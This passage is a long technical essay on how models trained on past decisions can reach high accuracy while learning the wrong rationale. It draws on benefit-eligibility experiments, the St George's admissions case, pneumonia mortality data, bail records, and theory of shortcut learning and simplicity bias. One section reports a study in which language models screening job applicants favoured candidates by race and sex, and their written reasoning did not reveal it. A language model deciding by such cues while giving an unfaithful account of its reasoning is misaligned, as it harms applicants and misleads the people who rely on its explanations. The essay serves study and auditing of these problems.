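They also measured what Bench-Capon had shown in graphs. A dedicated test set contains cases a model can answer correctly only if it has learned one chosen condition. For the age condition, they generated 40,000 claimants who met the other five conditions and differed only in age and sex. Claimants in a second set differed only in distance and type of patient.

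Approximate accuracy in the replication, in per cent:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, several failures possible | 99 | 71–73 | 50–53 | 50 |
| 2,400 cases, one failure each | 96 | 91 | 86 | 86 |
| 50,000 cases, several failures possible | 99.8 | 81–83 | 60–65 | 64–67 |
| 50,000 cases, one failure each | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97 |

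With 2,400 ordinary training cases, the networks performed at chance level on both dedicated sets. Half the claimants in the distance set were eligible, so a network would score 50% by paying everyone. In the age set 57.5% were ineligible, so a network that refused everyone would have scored 57.5%, higher than the trained networks did.

Training on 50,000 ordinary cases helped only partly. The networks were almost perfect on the ordinary test but still got more than a third of the age cases wrong on average. A larger training set contains more claimants who fail only the age condition, but they make up the same small share of the total, so learning that condition still improves overall accuracy only slightly.

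Training on single failures made a much bigger difference. With 50,000 such cases, the networks placed the pension age at 60 for women and 65 for men, so the fifteen-year errors disappeared. With only 2,400 cases, training on single failures lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about three percentage points, so someone choosing between two networks by that test would have picked the one that ignored the distance to the hospital.

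The networks could represent the difficult conditions. Steging and colleagues also built a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise features. Networks trained on 50,000 cases learned both conditions well, scoring around 98% or more on the dedicated sets, even when the training cases could fail both. An ineligible claimant in this version could fail at most two conditions, so ignoring one would have caused many more errors than in the full benefit.

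For *Responsible AI* (2021), a bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised, Rijsbosch built a separate test set for each of the six conditions. After ordinary training on 2,400 cases, the networks had learned none of the conditions perfectly. Accuracy was about 86% on the two yes/no conditions and below 80% on the other four, including only 50% on distance. A network can reach 98% accuracy with partial knowledge of several conditions, whereas the arithmetic above treats each condition as either known or unknown. The number of conditions is therefore only a rough summary of what a network has learned. Rijsbosch also found high accuracy and unlearned conditions with a second invented dataset, which used real eligibility conditions for a Dutch childcare benefit.

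### The duty to repair damage in Dutch law

Steging and colleagues also used a real rule, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which set out when someone must repair damage they caused. The act must be unlawful, for example because it violated someone's right or a statutory duty without justification. It must also be imputable to the person, either through their own fault or because the law or common opinion holds them answerable. Even then, there is no duty to repair if the violated norm was not meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.

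The researchers described each case with ten yes/no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases. A duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which included practically every possible case, were right almost every time, but a lookup table would have done just as well. Other networks, trained on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the possibilities, scored between 98% and 99% on an ordinary test in which half the cases involved a duty.

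The dedicated set for imputability contained 128 cases that met all the other conditions, and in 16 of them the act was not imputable to anyone. The networks with three hidden layers averaged 0.875 on those 16 cases, where the correct output is 0. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the networks wrongly classified the act as imputable in 87.5% of the cases where it was not.

The same networks were 91.45% accurate on the whole set, but a network that treated every act as imputable would score 87.5%. This accuracy doesn't quite match the average output. If the networks made all their errors on the 16 non-imputable cases, they got about 68% of those cases wrong, whereas the average output suggests 87.5%. On either figure, they largely ignored the condition.

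The makeup of the 1,024 cases helps explain why. The act is not imputable in 128 of them, but 112 of those also fail another condition. Imputability alone therefore decides the outcome in just 16 of the 912 cases without a duty. A training set of 500 has 250 cases without a duty, so it contains about four of this kind on average. A network that ignored imputability and got everything else right would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test.

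Unlawfulness alone decides 56 of the 912 cases, or about fifteen in a training set of 500. The networks did better on this condition, with an average output of 0.018 for lawful acts. However, their accuracy on the set dedicated to this condition was 93%, so they seem to have made more errors than one would expect from such a low average.

### A three-step test of a model's rationale

From these experiments Steging and colleagues derived a general procedure:

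1. Measure the model's accuracy in the usual way, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the domain to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one element of the rationale.
3. Run the model on these sets and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. The procedure needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any type of model. The bank in the loan example could build a test set in which income and instalment vary independently of district, with as many well-paid people from Z as from elsewhere. The district rule would do no better than chance on this set.

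A later paper by the same researchers adds a fourth step, which is to retrain the model on data, such as single failures, tailored to the weaknesses that the test revealed. In *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) report that they also tried tools that estimate how much each feature contributes to a decision, but these could not fully expose an unsound rationale.

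The main limitation of dedicated tests is that someone has to know the conditions in order to test for them, as Bench-Capon had already pointed out. Without prior knowledge, nobody looking at the 1993 networks could have told that the rule included more than the four conditions the networks seemed to use. Passing a dedicated test is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the condition that the experts thought of. A model could handle age perfectly and still rely on something that the test set holds constant.

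Steging and colleagues concede that where full knowledge is available, a system built directly from it would beat their networks on accuracy, rationale and explanation, and Bench-Capon later argued for such systems in law. But the test can still be useful when knowledge is partial. A benefits office may be certain about the pension age but unable to state everything its officers consider. It could take applications that officers granted, change only the applicant's age to 30 and check whether the model now refuses them.

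### Later work with the same datasets

*Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues, reviews very different methods that other researchers have tested on the hospital-visit data. HeRo, a program from 2003, produced explicit rules with high accuracy but left out the contributions condition. A 2005 method also had the most trouble with contributions until an expert explained why six misclassified cases failed. Its rules were then correct except for a slightly inaccurate distance threshold.

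The condition that a model misses depends on the learning method as well as the data. The neural networks had trouble with the conditions on age and distance, which combine two features in unusual ways. HeRo had trouble with the condition on contributions, which requires any four of five features. HeRo's rules were readable but incomplete, and the omission was easy to spot for someone who knew the six conditions.

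Not every study that uses the hospital-visit data checks whether the model learned the known rule. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) applied a method that decides new cases by comparing them with old ones. It measured accuracy on the data but left a thorough evaluation of rationales out of scope, although researchers had developed the dataset for that purpose. In one variant, many of the learned models contained very few cases, or only a default answer.

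Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (2025), made both datasets more like real case files by having a language model write up each case as prose. In one tort case, a woman sues the maker of an electric kettle that sprayed hot water over her. A neural network then extracted the features from the text, and a second program learned explicit rules from them. The combined system performed about as well as leading classifiers, and people can read the rules it applies. Either part can cause errors. For example, a correct rule gives the wrong answer if the network extracts the wrong age for the claimant.

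In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2026), Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who also carried out the replication, generate legal reasoning problems of adjustable complexity to test language models. Each problem has an unambiguous correct answer, which is known, as with the invented benefit, because the researchers built the problem.

### The objection that the cases are artificial

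All the experiments on the benefit and on Dutch tort law used generated cases. In a 1999 paper, the legal scholar Hunter called Bench-Capon's study the most methodologically appropriate of its kind, but objected that its training and test sets were drawn from rules. Hunter therefore thought the study was about simulating necessary conditions, not about legal neural networks.

Verheij replies that Hunter missed the importance of the result, which is that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that led to them. But Verheij agrees with Hunter that the networks could not respond to new circumstances, take account of a landmark precedent or weigh the values behind a decision, all of which are typical of law.

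How serious the objection is depends on the claim. An invented benefit can supply the one counterexample needed to show that high accuracy does not guarantee a sound rationale. Bench-Capon had a good reason to invent one, because no one could have judged the networks' rationale in a poorly understood real domain. But the experiments can't show how often models trained on real records miss a condition, or how large the resulting errors are, because both depend on the mix of cases, which the researchers chose.

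Some variations used less tidy data. Bench-Capon blurred the sharp boundaries of the conditions and got broadly the same results. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), used a model of the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights) that legal experts had helped build. The outcome depends on five issues, which depend on 32 yes/no factors. The researchers still generated the cases instead of using real ones, because experts would have had to extract the factors from real judgments by hand.

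The networks in this study learned much more of the rule. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After training on 5,000 cases, the networks averaged 99.49 on the ordinary test. On the dedicated sets, they averaged at least 99.8 for three of the issues, and 93.09 and 94.94 for the two most complex ones. Retraining on cases that failed only one issue raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08. It also slightly improved the score on the ordinary test, so improving a model's rationale does not always reduce its accuracy.

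The researchers then tried reducing the training data, flipping some of the facts and removing some of them. Each change damaged both accuracy and rationale. Training on single failures remained better with small datasets, with missing facts and with up to about 30% of the facts flipped. This is encouraging for the method, but randomly flipped facts don't closely resemble the errors in real files. The researchers suggest flipping the outcomes might be more realistic.

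Adding real text does not necessarily help either. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a pilot with a model trained on synthetic rule-based decisions. Researchers trained one copy further on the synthetic mixture, and another on a version with 40% of the synthetic examples replaced by decisions about real privacy policies. The second copy did worse on questions about contracts, which neither copy had seen in training. The pilot used a single run, and the second copy may have done worse because it had fewer synthetic examples rather than because it had real ones.

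### Which training set real claims resemble

Bench-Capon asked whether real claims would look more like the data in which ineligible claimants failed several conditions or the data in which they failed one. People tend to claim a benefit only if they think they have some chance of getting it, so ineligible claimants should fail on one or two conditions, and by a small margin. Their records would resemble the single-failure data, from which the networks learned most of the rule.

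Bench-Capon did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions. This is plausible for the pension age, which everybody knows, but less so for a contribution record. A single circumstance may also cause a claimant to fail more than one condition. Someone who has lived abroad for years may be absent from the UK and have gaps in their contributions, so a model could identify most such people without learning both conditions.

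The mix of claimants can also change while the rule stays the same. Suppose the benefits office trains a model on claims from people who knew little about the conditions, and then publishes an online eligibility checker. People who fail several conditions stop applying, and most of the ineligible people who still apply have misjudged only one condition. If the model resembles Bench-Capon's first networks and half the claims are still valid, its accuracy could drop from 99% to about 75%, and all the additional errors would be payments to people who don't qualify.

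## What records of past decisions contain besides the rule

In the hospital-visit experiments, every label was correct because a program computed it from the six conditions. Real files contain decisions by people, who may have reacted to something they should have ignored. Their decisions may also have changed the outcomes recorded later, and the file may show no outcome for applicants they turned away. Some of their decisions were also wrong. A model that matches the file perfectly will go wrong in a different way in each of these situations.

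### Names and birthplaces at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to decide which applicants the school should interview. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that Franglen, who also assessed applications, wanted to save time and make the assessors more consistent. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those it interviewed received an offer.

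*A blot on the profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson, explains that Franglen analysed how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

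In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their race or sex. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school, which cooperated and offered places to three people it had rejected.

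The program reproduced an existing bias. *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) quotes a Commission spokesperson, from a newspaper of the time, as saying that the program "merely replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". Accounts differ on whether Franglen set the weights by hand or, as Buckley describes, had the program fit them to earlier years' decisions. In both accounts, the program was meant to agree with the panel.

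That aim also explains why the 1979 comparison caused no concern. Suppose the program had copied the panel exactly, penalties included, and Franglen had then deleted the penalties. With a fixed number of interviews, up to 60 applicants would have gained an interview and the same number would have lost one. The fairer program would have disagreed with the panel about at most 120 of 2,000 applicants, so they would have agreed at least 94% of the time. IEEE Spectrum treats the 90–95% figure as a rate of agreement. If that is correct, a program without the penalties could have scored about as well as the one the school adopted.

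The panel itself marked people down for their surnames, like loan officers who refuse everyone from district Z on purpose, so surname was not a spurious proxy for the panel's decisions. A model that perfectly fits such decisions discriminates exactly as much as the people who made them.

The practice was also hard to defend as a stand-in for a legitimate criterion. *A Blot on the Profession* considers the argument that some overseas doctors lack the English to practise, and calls discrimination by name an inefficient way of excluding them. At St George's it could not serve even that purpose, because everyone who applied on the national form would have had good English.

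Anyone who opened the program could have read the weights. Some staff did, during an internal review, and asked why name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. The Commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who knew did not report the bias. The explicit weights did not prevent the discrimination, but the Commission later had concrete evidence of it because of them.

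Evidence of this kind was scarce at other medical schools. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so other schools may have been worse. But these percentages are hard to interpret without the share among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the application form did not ask about race. The Commission recommended adding that question.

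### Language models as screeners

An employer can now ask a general language model to screen applicants, as Franglen's program did. The model learns from a vast collection of text and then from further training by its developer, not from one panel's decisions, so an auditor has no single record to compare it with.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whether to interview job applicants. They varied the signals of an applicant's race and sex and compared the interview rates. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction to avoid bias removed the differences, but it stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of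 candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White applicants and women over men. The models also responded to indirect cues such as an applicant's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it.

The effect runs in the opposite direction from the one at St George's, so these models were not just repeating old discrimination in hiring. The test shows that race and sex affected the answers, but it can't show which part of the training was responsible. That is much harder to find out for a model trained on so many sources than it was for a program based on one panel's decisions.

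### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Whether a patient dies may depend on what the doctors did, so a model trained on outcomes may still reflect the doctors' prejudices, even though death is not a matter of opinion.

In the 1990s a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on 14,199 adult patients from 78 hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 of them and tested the models on the other 4,352. The 46 features covered findings on admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. For each of the eight models, fewer than 1.5% died among the 30% of test patients it rated safest.

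The 1997 paper lists asthma as a feature but does not report how the models used it. Caruana, who had worked on that study, described this later with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One of the project's methods, which produced readable rules, learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

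None of the 46 features recorded intensive care, so asthma served as a proxy for it. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die on an ordinary ward. A model that fits the record perfectly would give patients with asthma a risk of 5%, which is correct as long as doctors keep sending them to intensive care. If the hospital sent them home because of their low score, 25% of them would die.

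In Pearl's notation, the records give P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). Testing the model on held-out patients doesn't reveal the difference, because they received the same care as the patients it was trained on. The relation between asthma and death changes only when someone acts on the model's prediction, and by then the error is harming patients.

Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a pneumonia model with this pattern good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many customers with asthma will die under the care they actually get.

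The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted-sum model. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have corrected that, but had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but the team could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

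Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each contribution separately. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the latter two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. Predicted risk also jumped at about age 86, which might be because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or might be an artefact of the model.

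They suggest either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion is the weaker repair because, with the numbers above, a model without the term would treat patients with asthma roughly like everyone else and estimate their risk at about 11%, far below the 25% they would face at home. Other features, such as wheezing, might also still carry some of the same information. The correct figure has to come from medical knowledge, because the hospital records contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

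### Outcomes that nobody could observe

The pneumonia data included no patients who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and assumed that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would produce the ideal data, but it would be unethical. The researchers instead suggested giving the model to a random selection of doctors and checking whether they could treat more patients at home without worse results.

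Bail records have the same gap as a bank's repayment records. US judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on what the judge predicts the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) compares judges with an algorithm, which is difficult because crimes are observable only for defendants whom a judge released. The labels are selective because a defendant in jail has no chance to commit the crime or to prove the judge wrong.

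Missing labels would do little harm if judges chose at random whom to release, but judges may use information that never reaches the file. Imagine 100 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history. In court, 40 of them threaten a witness, and the judge jails those 40 and releases the other 60. Six of the 60 commit a crime, and 20 of the 40 in jail would have done so if released. The recorded crime rate among those released is 10%, so a model that fits the record perfectly predicts 10% for anyone with these characteristics. If a court released all 100 based on this prediction, 26 would commit crimes.

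As with asthma, no test on held-out cases would reveal the problem, because the held-out defendants with known outcomes are also people whom judges chose to release. An analyst who fills the gaps by recording jailed defendants as having committed no crime makes the problem worse, because the characteristics that lead judges to jail people would look like signs of low risk.

The gap can completely hide the reason for a rule. Suppose the bank in the loan example trains a model on repayment instead of on its officers' decisions. If the officers apply their threshold strictly, everyone who received a loan has an income of at least three times the instalment, so the model cannot learn from the data that people below the threshold tend to default. Of the 200 applicants from district Z, only the ten who got loans have a label, and those ten could afford to repay. The model may therefore treat everyone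 from Z as perfectly safe, even though a model trained on the officers' decisions may refuse them all.

Differences between judges provide a partial solution. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and use a model to jail those with the highest predicted risk, until the release rate equals that of a stricter judge. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are on record because the lenient judge released them, so the researchers can compare their crimes with those of the strict judge's 80.

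The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, as they do when a court assigns cases more or less at random. The records also don't show what the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released, so the method can test a model that is stricter than the lenient judge but not one that would release more people.

### Wrong decisions on benefits

In the earlier examples, the labels accurately recorded what the panel preferred or what happened to a patient or defendant. But records of benefit claims may contain decisions that were wrong under the rules the officials meant to apply.

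Bench-Capon's *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* collects evidence of errors in benefits decisions. Experiments by Groothuis and Svensson on the Dutch General Assistance Act suggested that officials typically got more than 20% of decisions wrong. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported in 2004 that the error rate for Disability Living Allowance was 50%. For US disability insurance, Bench-Capon quotes only a reference to inconsistencies that suggest a "potentially high rate of errors". These figures may not measure the same thing. For example, a count of errors might include decisions that rested on too little evidence, and some of those may still have given the claimant the right result.

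The damage wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If officials get a yes/no decision wrong 20% of the time, at random and regardless of the facts, about 80 of every 100 claimants with identical facts will have the right decision on file. A model that gives all 100 the most common answer has recovered the rule, even though it disagrees with about 20 of the recorded decisions.

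A model that matches every training case has memorised the officials' mistakes too. Suppose officials decide 80% of claims correctly and err at random, and the model decides each new claim by copying one past decision on identical facts. The model is then also right 80% of the time, but it matches the officials' new decisions only 68% of the time, because the two agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). A model that has learned the rule matches 80% of new decisions, and no model can do better in the long run if the errors are purely random. A score well above 80% would mean that the errors are not random and that the model has learned to predict them.

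Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn them. If the officials who handle the hospital-visit benefit always forget that an out-patient's hospital must be at least 50 miles away, they pay people who don't qualify. A model trained on their decisions can learn the same mistake, match them perfectly on held-out cases and keep paying people who don't qualify. Training on more of their decisions would help average out random errors, but it wouldn't correct this one.

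The British committee found, for example, that practices differed between regions in ways that may have led to payments to people who were not eligible. Where the conditions for a benefit are the same across the country, a claimant's region should make no difference. But a model with region among its features would predict the officials' decisions better by using it. Because region affected those decisions but is not part of the law, relying on it would count as a mistake only if the model were tested against the statute.

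Bench-Capon points out that routine, high-volume decisions are the most likely both to contain errors and to seem suitable for AI. Landmark court cases have fewer errors, because good judges have time to consider them and other lawyers then examine the result. But there are few landmark cases, and machine learning usually needs many examples.

### Whether a flawed record is still worth using

Economists have argued that a biased record can still be worth using. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, consider an employer that predicts applicants' productivity from past performance reviews, knowing that managers may have marked down a disadvantaged group. They show that an employer that wants fair results should still train the most accurate model it can, with group membership among the features, and then deal with the bias by setting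 a different threshold for the disadvantaged group. As long as the reviews contain some information about productivity, discarding them or restricting the model only loses information.

The argument fits St George's quite well. If the panel took 15 points off every applicant with a non-European name and otherwise judged them as it judged everyone else, its ranking of applicants within that group is still sound. The school could add the 15 points back and use the corrected scores.

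Correcting the penalty by changing the threshold requires knowing that the penalty exists and how large it is, and the record shows neither. At St George's, the number was written in the program. In the reviews, the employer must rely on its own beliefs about how biased the managers were. Changing the threshold also can't correct the order within a group. The asthma patients who do best in intensive care may not be the ones who would do best at home, so a hospital couldn't work out which of them it could safely discharge by adjusting all their scores in the same way.

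Rambachan and colleagues also argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. In their model, a regulator who sees a firm's data, training procedure and decision rule can reduce discrimination below its level when people make all the decisions. They assume that members of different groups with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average. The St George's case supports the general point because investigators could examine the program's weights in a way they could not examine a panel's private judgements. But the program had made all the initial selections for about four years before anyone reported it to the Commission.

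## Why training settles on a proxy when the true rule also fits

A model had to reproduce the unwanted pattern to fit the St George's or pneumonia records well. But in the loan example, the officers' own rule fits the bank's records at least as well as the district rule. A model can still learn the district rule, partly by chance and partly because the usual training methods favour some features over others.

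### Many models fit the same records

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases. If those models behave differently on other kinds of case, the held-out score can't show which kind the procedure returned.

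Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this growth rate but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Yet in the standard model of epidemics, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on the value of D it starts from.

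Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies did this about equally well, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

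This variation distinguishes underspecification from the asthma problem, in which the best-fitting model is wrong for its purpose and every copy should have much the same fault. When the procedure is underspecified, some copies may be fine. Bench-Capon's three networks, for instance, had nearly equal accuracy, but only one responded to the claimant's age.

Geirhos and colleagues made a related argument in 2020. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits them with coining the term "shortcut learning" that year. D'Amour and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that many models can do well on cases like the training cases, but only some follow the intended solution, and seemingly arbitrary choices, such as the optimisation procedure, make some solutions easier to reach than others. The optimisation procedure can therefore favour a proxy.

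### A worked example with two features

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a task with one true feature and one proxy. Suppose the true feature is +1 when a loan should be granted and −1 when it should be refused. The proxy is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the true feature's in 95% of cases. The model computes a score, w₁ × true feature + w₂ × proxy, and grants the loan if the score is positive. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, it would make no errors.

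Training starts with both weights at zero. Every case then has a score of zero and the same loss, so all cases count equally in the first step. Each weight moves in proportion to the average, over all cases, of its feature's value times the correct answer (+1 for grant, −1 for refuse). This average is 1 for the true feature and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the proxy.

The well-paid commuter G has a true feature of +1 and a proxy of −3. After the first step, G's score is proportional to 1 × 1 − 2.7 × 3 = −7.1, so the model refuses the loan. It makes the same kind of error whenever the two features conflict. The proxy's size counts twice, because it makes the proxy's weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. If the proxy were +1 or −1, the first step would give weights proportional to 1 for the true feature and 0.9 for the proxy, so the true feature would narrowly outweigh it.

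In real data, a feature's size corresponds to how much of the input it takes up. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that in a set of red and green images of digits, colour accounted for about 25% of the variation in the raw data. Networks learn such high-variance features early in training.

How the weights change next depends on the loss function. A convenient choice is e^(−m), where m is the margin (the score multiplied by the correct answer). With this loss, cases that the model gets right by a wide margin have almost no influence, and the 5% it gets wrong have a lot. Those cases lower w₂ while the other 95% raise it. The two effects balance when 0.95 × e^(−3w₂) = 0.05 × e^(3w₂), which gives w₂ = ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. There is no such balance for w₁, because the true feature is right in every case and a larger w₁ always reduces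 the loss.

With a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) of 0.01 and no penalty on large weights, training proceeds roughly as follows:

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Score when the true feature is +1 and the proxy is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | −0.07 |
| 760 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 100 million | 13.0 | 0.49 | 11.5 |

After about 760 steps, the model gets the conflicting cases right, and its accuracy stays perfect from then on. But w₁ grows more and more slowly, because the steps shrink along with the loss. The proxy's contribution to the score is still 24% of the true feature's after 100,000 steps and 11% after 100 million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio generally falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t* over training time *t*, and that it falls more slowly the more often the proxy is right. The remaining weight can still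 cause errors if the proxy takes more extreme values than it did in training. After 100,000 steps, a proxy of −13 would outweigh a true feature of +1.

Many training procedures also penalise large weights to discourage overfitting. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights and λ is above about 0.083, the model in this example never gets the conflicting cases right, however long it trains.

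If the proxy is right in *every* training case, longer training doesn't help, even without a penalty. No case pushes w₂ down, so both weights keep growing in the ratio 1 to 3. Apart from scale, they approach the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that give every case a margin of at least 1. Here that requires w₁ + 3w₂ to be at least 1, which gives weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The true feature then supplies 0.1 of the margin and the proxy supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. When the two conflict, the margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gets the case wrong. Using the true feature alone would require a weight of 1, which makes the sum of squares ten times as large.

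A single conflicting case in the training data would change the maximum-margin solution to 1 and 0. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, so Nagarajan and colleagues ask why networks trained on them still rely on proxies. One reason is slow convergence. To test this, they took image data in which the proxy and the answer were unrelated, then duplicated the cases where the two agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks became more vulnerable to changes in the proxy, although the duplicates contained nothing new.

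The other reason is that real criteria rarely take only the values +1 and −1. Cows vary in shape, and separating many cows from many camels by shape takes larger weights than separating a few. The smallest weights therefore come from using the background for most of the pictures and shape for the exceptions. This second effect doesn't disappear with longer training.

### When the true rule is more complex than the proxy

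In the example above, the true feature was as simple to use as the proxy. The bias can be stronger when the true feature is more complex. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one experiment, they joined pairs of pictures so that one class had a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But networks of four standard designs, trained on the joined pictures, used only the digits, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers.

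Simplicity bias, the preference for simple features, can even lower the ordinary test score. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complex features that were always right. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly, but networks trained with it relied on it and scored about 95% on new cases. They scored 98% or more on the training cases, apparently because they had memorised many of the exceptions. Underspecification can't explain this, because the true rule would have scored higher on new cases.

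*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for a small network. In its task, the correct answer depends on whether two yes/no features match, so neither feature is informative alone. The distance condition in the hospital-visit benefit has this form. A third feature, the proxy, usually agrees with the answer. The network learns the proxy first, and exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the true rule. If exceptions to the proxy are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the proxy is right and 0% where it is wrong, even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the proxy.

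The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule as well. The proxy remains in a separate part of the network.

### How learning the proxy slows other learning

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why a network may stop learning once it has found the proxy. With the usual loss for classification, a case's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the proxy alone gives a case a margin of 5, that case has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on all the weights, including those for the true rule. The true rule may fit the case perfectly, but little training signal remains for learning it.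 The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

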